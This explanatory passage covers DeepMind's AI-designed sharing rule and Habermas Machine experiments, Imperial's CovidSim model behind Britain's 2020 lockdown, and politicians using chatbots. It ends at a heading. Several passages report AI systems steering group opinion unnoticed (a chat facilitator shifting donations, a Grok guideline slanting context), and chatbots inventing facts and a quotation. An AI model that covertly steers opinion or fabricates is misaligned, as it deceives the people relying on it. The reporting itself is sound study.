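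Testing explanations of public decisions would be much harder. Xu and colleagues knew which moles were cancerous, so they could show that written explanations misled people. Researchers could measure whether an explanation made voters more willing to accept an AI-drafted pension reform, but they would have no correct answers to compare the votes with. They couldn't tell whether the explanation had persuaded voters to accept a bad reform or honestly informed them about a good one.

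## Groups that voted on an AI's proposals

Most of the studies of public attitudes asked people about imaginary systems. In two experiments at Google DeepMind, people voted on something an AI system had produced. Players in the first experiment earned money under an AI-designed rule and then voted on whether to keep the rule. In the second, people read a statement that an AI system had written to express their group's common ground, and ranked it against other statements. People did not need to know how the AI system had arrived at its proposal in either experiment.

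### A game about sharing

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied the old political question of how people should divide wealth they create together. They put online players into groups of four. In each round, every player received some coins and privately chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player, chosen at random, received 10 coins in every round. The other three received 2, 4, 6 or 8 each, or 10 in the groups where everyone was equal.

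The researchers took three rival rules from political philosophy:

- Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
- Under the libertarian rule, each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Under the liberal egalitarian rule, players get shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose Ann has 10 coins, and Ben, Cal and Dee have 4 each. Ann puts in 5, Ben 4, Cal 2 and Dee none. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules pay out as follows.

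| | Coins | Put in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Cal | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Dee | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The fractions in the last column are 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0. They add up to 2, so Ben gets half the fund and Ann and Cal get a quarter each.

Players also keep the coins they held back, so with equal shares Dee finishes the round with 8.4 coins and Ben, who gave everything, finishes with 4.4. Each coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the giver gets back only 0.4 coins. In the experiment, contributions under this rule fell from round to round.

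The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the rich player far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule can give the rich player back less than she contributes. If all four players put in everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins and each gets 8.8, so Ann puts in 10 coins and gets back 8.8. Rich players held back under this rule, especially when the others were much poorer, and that left less for everyone to share.

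### Training a rule on simulated votes

An AI system may have to try thousands of rules before it finds a good one, and the researchers could not hold a live election on each. So they trained neural networks to imitate human players. Each network predicted how many coins a person would put in next, based on the earlier rounds.

The imitation players also needed a way to vote. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with. For each rule, the researchers divided a player's payout in every round by that player's starting coins and added up the results. If *D* is the difference between the totals under two rules, the player voted for the first rule with probability

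1/(1 + e^(−1.4*D*))

If a rule pays Ben 4 coins more over the whole game, his *D* is 4/4 = 1, and he votes for it with a probability of 80%. The same 4 coins give Ann a *D* of only 0.4 and a probability of 64%. An AI system could therefore win a poorer player's vote with fewer coins.

Another network designed the rule. It received each player's coins and contribution for the round and divided the fund into four shares. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward was the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. Training adjusted the network 10,000 times, using 2,048 votes each time. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new people, added those people's choices to the training data and repeated the process.

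Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, said in a University of Exeter (2022) press release that the AI had found its policies only by learning to maximise human votes. More precisely, it maximised predicted human votes.

The finished rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one in paying people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Ann and Cal would be close to the cut-off. The researchers gave the network no memory of earlier rounds so that they could plot the whole rule on one chart and describe it in words, even though the training process was hard to follow.

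### How the players voted

Players spent ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again for more money. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. If three of the four players chose the AI's rule, for example, they had a 75% chance of playing under it.

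| Rival rule | Voters | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The AI's rule had its weakest result against the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had already proposed. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes when all players had equal coins and 54.5% when inequality was moderate. In the most unequal groups, where sharing is most contentious, it won 47.4%, which is too close to half to show which rule players preferred.

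The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave too little to poor players who contributed generously. An experienced economist might have been a stronger opponent.

Players did not know who had designed either rule. Koster and colleagues accept that people might have preferred the human referees if they had known, and the German experiment on the EU budget suggests that some would have.

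### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Players can judge a sharing rule by the coins it brings them, but disputes about issues such as immigration depend on arguments, so DeepMind's second system works with text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator. Participants write to it in private and never talk to each other.

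A group usually had five members, who discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picked a winner. The system repeated this to produce several winning drafts.
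4. The participants ranked those drafts themselves, and then wrote criticisms of the one that came top.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements. The participants ranked these too, and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, gives each draft a score for each person. If two drafts have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)), which is 73% when the first draft scores one point higher.

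Some drafts were nearly identical, which could have split the vote. Suppose three people favour a compromise and two favour a tougher statement, and the system has drafted the compromise in three similar wordings. If each person has one vote, the three supporters of the compromise may each choose a different wording, and the tougher statement then wins with two votes. The system avoids this with the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time using each person's full ranking. Each version of the compromise then beats the tougher statement by three to two.

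### What the participants preferred

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement that won. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

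That is a clear but modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements more highly. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

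The criticisms were useful. In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into the revision, the researchers had another 245 people compare revisions based on their criticisms with statements from a system that had not seen the criticisms. These participants preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

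Some participants also changed their minds. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. A group that moves from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split gains 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

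Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. But opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so the cause may be good mediation in general.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants were volunteers from an online research platform. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. The foundation selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups.

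Agreement within the groups rose again. On some questions, opinion across the whole assembly also moved in one direction:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

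Only the first two shifts are statistically firm. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group with a mistaken belief about crime rates had no one to correct it.

### What the votes verify

The sharing experiment tested whether these players preferred the AI's rule to a rival, and their votes showed which one they preferred. Everyone played under both rules, so they could compare the outcomes from experience, which nobody can do with two pension reforms.

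Readers of a group statement could tell whether it expressed their view, but not what would happen if a government acted on it. For example, a rise in support for sending fewer people to prison is not evidence of how that policy would affect crime.

A vote also compares only the options on the ballot. DeepMind chose the alternatives in both experiments, although one of them, the liberal egalitarian rule, came from a tournament that searched a family of rules for the strongest rival. DeepMind has published the data from both studies, so outsiders can recount the votes themselves. Repeating the experiments with new participants would be a stronger check.

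The votes also have to come from people. Both systems relied on simulated voters, the first to train its sharing rule and the second to choose among drafts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows why relying on simulated voters alone, though cheaper, would be risky. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In the closest comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether the answer was correct. DeepMind's simulated voters had learned from human choices and may be more accurate, but researchers can only find out by asking people.

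*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time. It points out that a faster AI mediator does not reduce that time. But if the representatives also approved the result, nobody affected by it would have checked it.

### Majorities and minorities

Suppose a rule takes 10 coins from one member of a group of five, gives 2 coins to each of the others and wastes the remaining 2. It could win by four votes to one, even though it would make the group poorer overall, entirely at one member's expense.

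Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most countries. That is a fair answer for taxes on the rich, but it leaves a poor or unpopular minority unprotected.

In the game, a rich player could restrain the majority by keeping their coins. The AI rule trained on self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer players in unequal groups. The rich player then stopped contributing, so even the poorer players ended up with less, and the rule lost the vote. A religious minority facing a hostile law usually has no such leverage. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's objective, much as countries write it into law, but voters in the experiment did not choose the objective.

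Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the Habermas Machine gave to minority opinions. They used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement with the question. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, presumably because the minority had more to criticise. This is good evidence that the system did not simply repeat the majority's position, but it does not show whether the statements kept the minority's reasons.

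The people who design such a system still decide how much a minority should count. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version that could weigh everyone equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. They also warn that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English. A real vote only partly corrects this, because the drafts those people would have liked may never reach the ballot. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes.

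Some critics object to treating a vote as the measure of democracy. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, argue that the sharing experiment was experimental economics with machine learning added, and did not deserve the name "Democratic AI". They say democracy also needs political leadership, organisations that speak for different groups, and debate in which people may change their minds, and that an algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for this debate.

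The Habermas Machine partly answers this last point, since participants criticised the drafts and some changed their views. But *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a new objection from Volpe, who argued in 2025 that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation, because Habermas did not think debate should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024, writing that a statement can record a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. That is possible, but participants' ratings do not distinguish this kind of endorsement from real agreement.

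### Endorsement through wording

People may also endorse a statement because it is well written. They are especially likely to endorse a vague one, since both sides can interpret it as supporting their own view. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in groups of five, but warned in 2026 that a system seeking approval from much larger groups might produce short, bland ones.

A more serious worry is that an AI mediator could steer people towards a particular view. In the 2024 study, groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not clearly more likely to move that way. This is reassuring about slant for or against a proposal, though this comparison could miss subtler kinds of influence. Participants also almost never reported unwanted pressure in surveys after the discussions, but this is weaker evidence because people may not notice that they are being steered.

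A newer DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that concern. In it, 879 people divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. They talked in groups of three for five minutes at a time, in most rounds with an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it included everyone. Measures of who spoke showed no improvement in inclusion.

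The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. The finding about steering comes from an exploratory analysis, and a facilitator in a live chat does a different job from the Habermas Machine. Even so, the study shows that people can approve of a process without noticing how it affects their decision.

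A slant can come from a small part of an AI's instructions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the context the chatbot Grok writes for social media posts leaned against abortion. When the researchers removed one guideline from Grok's instructions, the lean was no longer statistically significant. A vote on the finished text would not reveal such a guideline, but an outside auditor with access to the instructions could find it.

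One way to reduce the risk is to keep AI out of the drafting. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, warns against AI that weighs competing views for citizens and prefers uses such as live translation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested another limited use, a chatbot that helped people think through their own views before they met in groups of three, without directing them towards an answer. Among 1,173 people, this improved the quality of the later discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with no preparation, and by nearly as much compared with reflecting alone. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. Participants in the study wrote and argued for themselves, so they were not exposed to persuasive AI-written text.

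### From a small group to a country

Players in the sharing game earned up to £8 and played for about half an hour. They had not worked for their coins, they could not form parties, and the rule did not affect anyone outside the group. People who have saved for forty years may feel differently about redistribution. The game is therefore poor evidence about which tax system a country would prefer, though it is good evidence that an AI system can find a popular rule when people can try it repeatedly.

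Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to develop policies, reject "AI government" and leave the decision to elected representatives. The research has continued in papers and laboratory experiments. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) examines whether an AI system could share out a common resource in ways that encourage people to replenish it. This setup is closer to a real economy because today's payments affect how much is available tomorrow.

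Individual preferences are also only part of how a democracy works. *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine study. According to The New World, they argue that preventing democratic decline depends equally on institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. A group statement that everyone endorses has no effect if the party in power ignores it.

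*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a high level of endorsement will reflect only the views of those who took part.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage, whereas it is hard to check whether a single summary of a thousand opinions includes some that nobody expressed.

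Staging can distort the result, though. If each stage were a simple majority vote, a proposal could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 people. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises and need not produce this outcome, but the possibility is a good reason to end with a vote of all 1,000.

Real political stakes would also give people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who mildly opposes a new housing estate could tell the system that the estate would ruin their life, hoping to shift the compromise in their favor. The payment rule in the sharing game removed any advantage from dishonest voting, but the Habermas Machine assumes that people describe their opinions sincerely. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues called it an open question whether people would take part in good faith. They intend the system's statements as nonbinding proposals for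 people to revise or reject.

They also give an example of how slow public consultation can be without such tools. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were fair to older people and other groups. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the alternatives through many rounds of consultation, and took 20 years to settle on a formula with ten variables, which both doctors and patient groups widely praised.

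## The epidemic model behind Britain's 2020 lockdown

In March 2020 the British government had only days to decide how to respond to Covid-19. It relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. CovidSim was a simulation that researchers had written by hand, not AI, but outsiders could not inspect it when ministers acted on its results. Several groups have checked it since, so it is a well-documented case of people testing opaque advice after a government had followed it.

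### What the March 2020 study projected

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic but let it run until enough people were immune. Suppression would reduce contact between people so much that each infected person passed the virus to fewer than one other on average. It would have to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine was available, which could take 18 months or more.

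CovidSim created an artificial population resembling that of Great Britain, with simulated people living in households and attending schools and workplaces. The virus spread by chance when they met. About a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and the rest elsewhere. The researchers assumed, mainly from Chinese data, that each early case would infect 2.4 other people if nobody took precautions, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. The main results for Great Britain were:

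| Strategy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation (isolating cases and their households, distancing for over-70s) | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression (isolating cases and their households, distancing for everyone, closing schools and universities) | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | within capacity |

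The range for suppression depends on how many intensive care cases the government waits for before it acts. Ferguson and colleagues called the first scenario unlikely because people would probably change their behaviour anyway. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

Neil Ferguson, who led the team, described its part in the decision in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023). He says the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, had been discussing CovidSim results since 25 February. On 13 March he asked National Health Service (NHS) representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no. The next day officials asked Imperial for slides comparing the two strategies. He believes senior ministers saw the slides on 15 March.

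In Ferguson's view, the government had therefore essentially made its choice before Report 9 came out. New data from intensive care units also suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than SAGE had thought. The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown stricter than any set of measures in the report.

### Why outsiders could not follow the code

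Imperial did not publish CovidSim's code with the report. It had adapted the program from an older model of pandemic influenza, and Ferguson describes the original code as "relatively monolithic", meaning that it was not divided into parts a reader could study one at a time. Programmers from Microsoft and the software platform GitHub helped reorganise the code before Imperial released it in April 2020.

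Publishing the code ended the secrecy, but the program was still hard to understand, and software engineers soon criticized it. They complained that it had too few automated tests and could give different results when someone ran it twice with the same settings. One anonymous reviewer wanted every paper based on the code withdrawn. Critics also objected that the released version was not the one that had produced the March results.

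Some variation between runs is intentional, because CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. But two runs that start from the same random numbers should normally give the same result. If they don't, it is harder to tell a programming error from chance. The critics had found a real weakness but had not shown that it changed the report's conclusions.

### Reproducing the published results

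Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, tested whether the released code produced the published figures. He runs Codecheck with Daniel Nüst. The project, funded by Mozilla, checks the code behind scientific studies (Laird, 2020, *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen’s Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*). Eglen reran all the simulations on a Cambridge computer with help from Kacper Kornet, according to DAMTP, the university's applied mathematics department. The certificate (CODECHECK, 2020), dated 29 May, ten weeks after the report, confirmed that he could reproduce the results.

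Eglen's reproduction of the results is good evidence that Imperial had not invented or miscopied its figures. It is weaker evidence that the program was correct, because a program with a consistent error will repeat it on every run. Eglen used the reorganised code, and the University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology. He could have reproduced the figure of 510,000 deaths even if the true fatality rate had been 0.1%.

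Another team, from Amsterdam, London and Poznań, did test the original program. They reproduced the report's results exactly on Microsoft's cloud computers but not on a Linux machine. The critics' concern about the quality of the code was therefore reasonable, even though the code did produce the published figures.

### How uncertain inputs affect the results

In 2021, the same team published a sensitivity analysis, a test of how much a model's results change when its inputs are varied. CovidSim had 940 inputs, many of which it did not use for Covid-19. With advice from Imperial, the team tried varying 60 of them and selected the 19 that seemed to matter most. They gave each a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

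Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average in the new analysis was almost twice that, and a few results were five or six times as high. To compare the uncertainty in the inputs with the uncertainty in the results, the team divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean. The average was 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for projected deaths, so the uncertainty grew by a factor of

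0.61 / 0.195 ≈ 3.1

In the other scenario it roughly doubled.

Real epidemics magnify small differences in the same way, so this magnification does not imply a programming error. If each infected person infects 1.2 others, one case leads to about 6 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each infects 1.3 others, an increase of 8%, it leads to about 14.

Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The last two depend on how people behave. Imperial had warned SAGE in February that it had no reliable estimates of what most of the proposed measures would achieve. Report 9 should have shown a wider range of results for suppression, and Ferguson accepts that the team would have explored more scenarios with more time.

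The sensitivity analysis did not cover the projection of 510,000 deaths. Projected deaths rise in proportion to the fatality rate, so the rate's effect on that figure is easy to calculate. Report 9 gave a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality rate, which corresponds to about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

The conclusion about hospitals was much firmer. Mitigation would have produced at least eight times as many intensive care patients as hospitals could take. Even if only a third as many people had needed intensive care, demand would still have been nearly three times capacity.

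### Comparison with other models

The government's official modelling group, SPI-M-O, usually asked at least three teams to work on the same question, and never fewer than two. Ferguson calls comparing the teams' results the group's main way of validating models. On 3 March, SAGE saw mitigation results from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which had reached similar conclusions. By 25 March, SPI-M-O was using results from three teams (SPI-M-O, 2020). The London School's study later passed a separate code check, according to CODECHECK.

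Imperial also obtained almost identical results for the UK with a simpler model. A rough version does not even need a simulation. If people mix at random and each early case infects 2.4 others, the share of the population that eventually catches the virus, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−2.4*z*)

The solution is about 88%. With 65 million people in Great Britain and a fatality rate of 0.9%, that gives

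65 million × 0.88 × 0.009 ≈ 515,000 deaths

The close match with 510,000 is partly luck, since only 81% of people caught the virus in CovidSim. But the match shows that the size of the projection did not depend on an obscure coding error.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence for the assumptions they share, as with the AI weather models that missed the same records. None of the models that SPI-M-O used before the lockdown included care homes, where many people later died. Comparing the models with each other could not have shown how much this omission mattered.

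Waiting for several teams to agree can also do harm. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, but that SPI-M-O did not include such estimates in its consensus until after 1 March. If infections double every four days, they increase about thirtyfold in 20 days.

### Comparison with what happened

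According to The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025), about 230,000 deaths in the UK have been linked to Covid-19. This is less than half of the 510,000 that Imperial projected, but the projection assumed that nobody would do anything about the virus, whereas the real total covers several years of restrictions, vaccines and new variants. The difference therefore does not show that Imperial exaggerated.

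The suppression scenarios were closer to what the government did, but they projected too few deaths. Heather Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives figures that imply about 48,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Report 9 projected at most 39,000 deaths in all of Great Britain over two years under its strictest suppression package, assuming its central infection rate.

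Ferguson attributes the underestimate to suppression starting later in the epidemic than in any of the scenarios. The virus also spread faster than the team had assumed, with each early case infecting about 2.8 to 3 others. But the report overestimated how many intensive care beds would be full at the peak, partly because patients spent less time in them than doctors had expected.

Researchers could check some of the assumptions separately. Later studies put the fatality rate in the first wave at about 1%, close to the 0.9% in Report 9, but the assumption that children were as likely as adults to catch the virus was wrong for those under 14. Measurements like these are better evidence about the model than the total number of deaths, because they do not depend on what the government would otherwise have done.

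The sensitivity team found that CovidSim did not match the actual deaths well even when they varied the 19 inputs. They suggested adjusting the scenario to fit the data, for example by starting the epidemic earlier. This could make the model more useful for later decisions, but a match to past deaths achieved this way would not be a prediction.

Countries with fewer restrictions offer a partial comparison for the projection of 510,000 deaths, which is about 0.8% of the population of Great Britain. Ferguson cites Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020. About 0.25% of its population died in November and December, and another 0.2% died in a second wave the following spring. Bulgaria's experience makes deaths on the projected scale plausible but doesn't confirm the figure, because the two countries differ in age, health and medical care, and Bulgarians also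 took some precautions.

### When a warning changes the outcome

An epidemic, unlike a hurricane, can change course because people act on a warning. If the warning works, the disaster it described doesn't happen.

A model might project 800 deaths in a town if schools and businesses stay open and 50 if they close. If the town closes them and 50 people die, the warning may have been correct, or it may have been a false alarm because the disease was milder than the model assumed and residents were already avoiding each other.

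| | Correct warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Projected deaths without closure | 800 | 800 |
| Actual deaths after closure | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths there would have been without closure | 800 | 60 |
| Lives saved by closure | 750 | 10 |

The first two rows are the town's entire record. The columns differ only in the last two rows, which nobody can observe. Supporters of the closure can cite the 50 deaths as proof that it worked, and opponents can cite them as proof that it was unnecessary.

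More warnings of this kind would not solve the problem, because if towns act on every serious warning, a model that always overestimates the danger could have the same record as an accurate model. Researchers would learn more from similar towns that stayed open, or from measuring how deadly the disease was. A randomised trial would be better still, but no government is likely to choose towns at random to leave unprotected during a deadly epidemic.

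The evidence on the virus's severity and on hospital capacity makes a false alarm on the scale of this example very unlikely for Britain. It does not show how many people would have died without the lockdown, because many had begun to stay at home before it started. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, assumed in his own model that frightened people would reduce their contacts without being told to, making the epidemic last up to 18 months. He projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought history did not support such a long epidemic, and he left spontaneous changes in behaviour out of Report 9.

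### Deaths, schooling, income and liberty

A model like CovidSim can estimate how many people will need hospital beds if contacts fall by a certain amount, or how much difference acting a week earlier would make, but it cannot determine how much schooling, income or freedom people should give up to prevent a death. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged in the report that "We do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy here".

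Ministers had to decide whether preventing more deaths justified long closures of schools and universities. If the government isolated cases and their households and introduced distancing whenever there were more than 100 new intensive care cases in a week, the model projected 87,000 deaths over two years. If schools and universities also closed during the periods of distancing, it projected 13,000 deaths, but the closures would be in force 77% of the time, or for about a year and a half.

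Like the two officials deciding on an evacuation, two ministers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether saving 74,000 lives justified the harm to children. But both would be relying on an estimate that exaggerated the benefit of closing schools, because the model assumed that young children caught the virus as easily as adults. Checking the model is therefore important even when the disagreement is about values.

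Economists can model some of the costs too. Imperial later developed a model, Daedalus, that divides the economy into 63 sectors and searches for the restrictions that preserve the most output while keeping hospital demand below a set limit. Someone still has to choose that limit, and economic output does not include the value of seeing one's family.

The word "viable" in Report 9 also reflected a choice of goal. Ferguson explained in his second statement that it meant meeting the government's goal of not overwhelming the NHS. Earlier British pandemic plans did not include that goal and assumed that doctors would ration treatment severely if they had to. On 10 March, six days before the report, Ferguson told an official in the prime minister's office that continuing with mitigation would have "a rational basis" if ministers understood and accepted the likely deaths.

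Ferguson says SAGE had little idea of the government's objectives, and that nobody formally compared the harm from overreacting with the harm from doing too little. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), defenders of SAGE argue that its job was to advise, and that elected politicians were responsible for balancing competing considerations. This division of labour is sensible, but it only works if politicians state their objectives and seek advice on the other harms.

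### What the Inquiry concluded

Hallett published the Inquiry's findings on these decisions in November 2025 and summed up the response as "too little, too late". The Inquiry found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government's lack of clear objectives had hampered it. Ministers repeatedly claimed to be "following the science", which gave the false impression that they were acting only on SAGE's advice. Some of the scientists received threats and abuse.

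The Inquiry also found that none of the four UK governments had examined the wider effects of a lockdown, including those of closing schools, seriously enough. According to a passage from its report reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), there was little evidence that substantial economic modelling reached decision-makers, and the process for giving economic and social advice was much more opaque than the scientific one. The public could eventually download CovidSim and test it, but there was much less analysis of the lockdown's economic and social effects for anyone to test.

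Hallett thought that by 23 March the governments had no choice but to lock down, because no government could tolerate the projected number of deaths. But she also thought they might have avoided a lockdown if they had introduced the restrictions of 16 March earlier. Her claim about what a government could tolerate is a moral judgement. Most people may well share it, but it doesn't follow from the projections alone.

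The Inquiry's best-known figure itself came from a model. The Inquiry's summary stated that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this wording too certain. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the estimate assumed both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March had started a week earlier. The summary mentioned only the lockdown, so readers could not tell which scenario the figure described.

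Two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusion that the lockdown came too late. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was "too definitive" but stood by that conclusion, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

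The estimate of 23,000 came from Ferguson's team at Imperial, which had also advised the government in March 2020, so it was not an independent check on Imperial's advice. The team used a different model, fitted to data from the epidemic, which gave the estimate a better factual basis than Report 9. But no one can observe how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on 16 March.

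## Governments that ask language models for policy advice

In March 2020, British ministers received CovidSim's results through a committee of scientists. Today a minister can directly ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a policy question and get a fluent answer within seconds.

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he consulted chatbots "quite often". He used ChatGPT and a French service, LeChat, for a second opinion, asking what other countries had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics said voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT, and technology experts warned that he might base decisions on false information and that sensitive material could end up in the training data of later models (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are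 governments using chatbots?*). His press secretary replied that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them "more as a sounding board".

The complaint about voters is a weak objection to what Kristersson described, because a prime minister who asks a chatbot for ideas still makes the decision and answers for it. The worry about false information is stronger, because a question about what other countries have done calls for facts, and language models sometimes invent them. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) reports that Kristersson's deputy, Ebba Busch, apologised that same month for using a made-up quotation. Outsiders would have to see the conversations to check the press secretary's assurance about security.

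*Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that a Chalmers University of Technology study found AI-written text in nearly one in ten motions, or about 300, from the latest parliamentary year. None of the politicians had disclosed it.

### Deloitte's invented references

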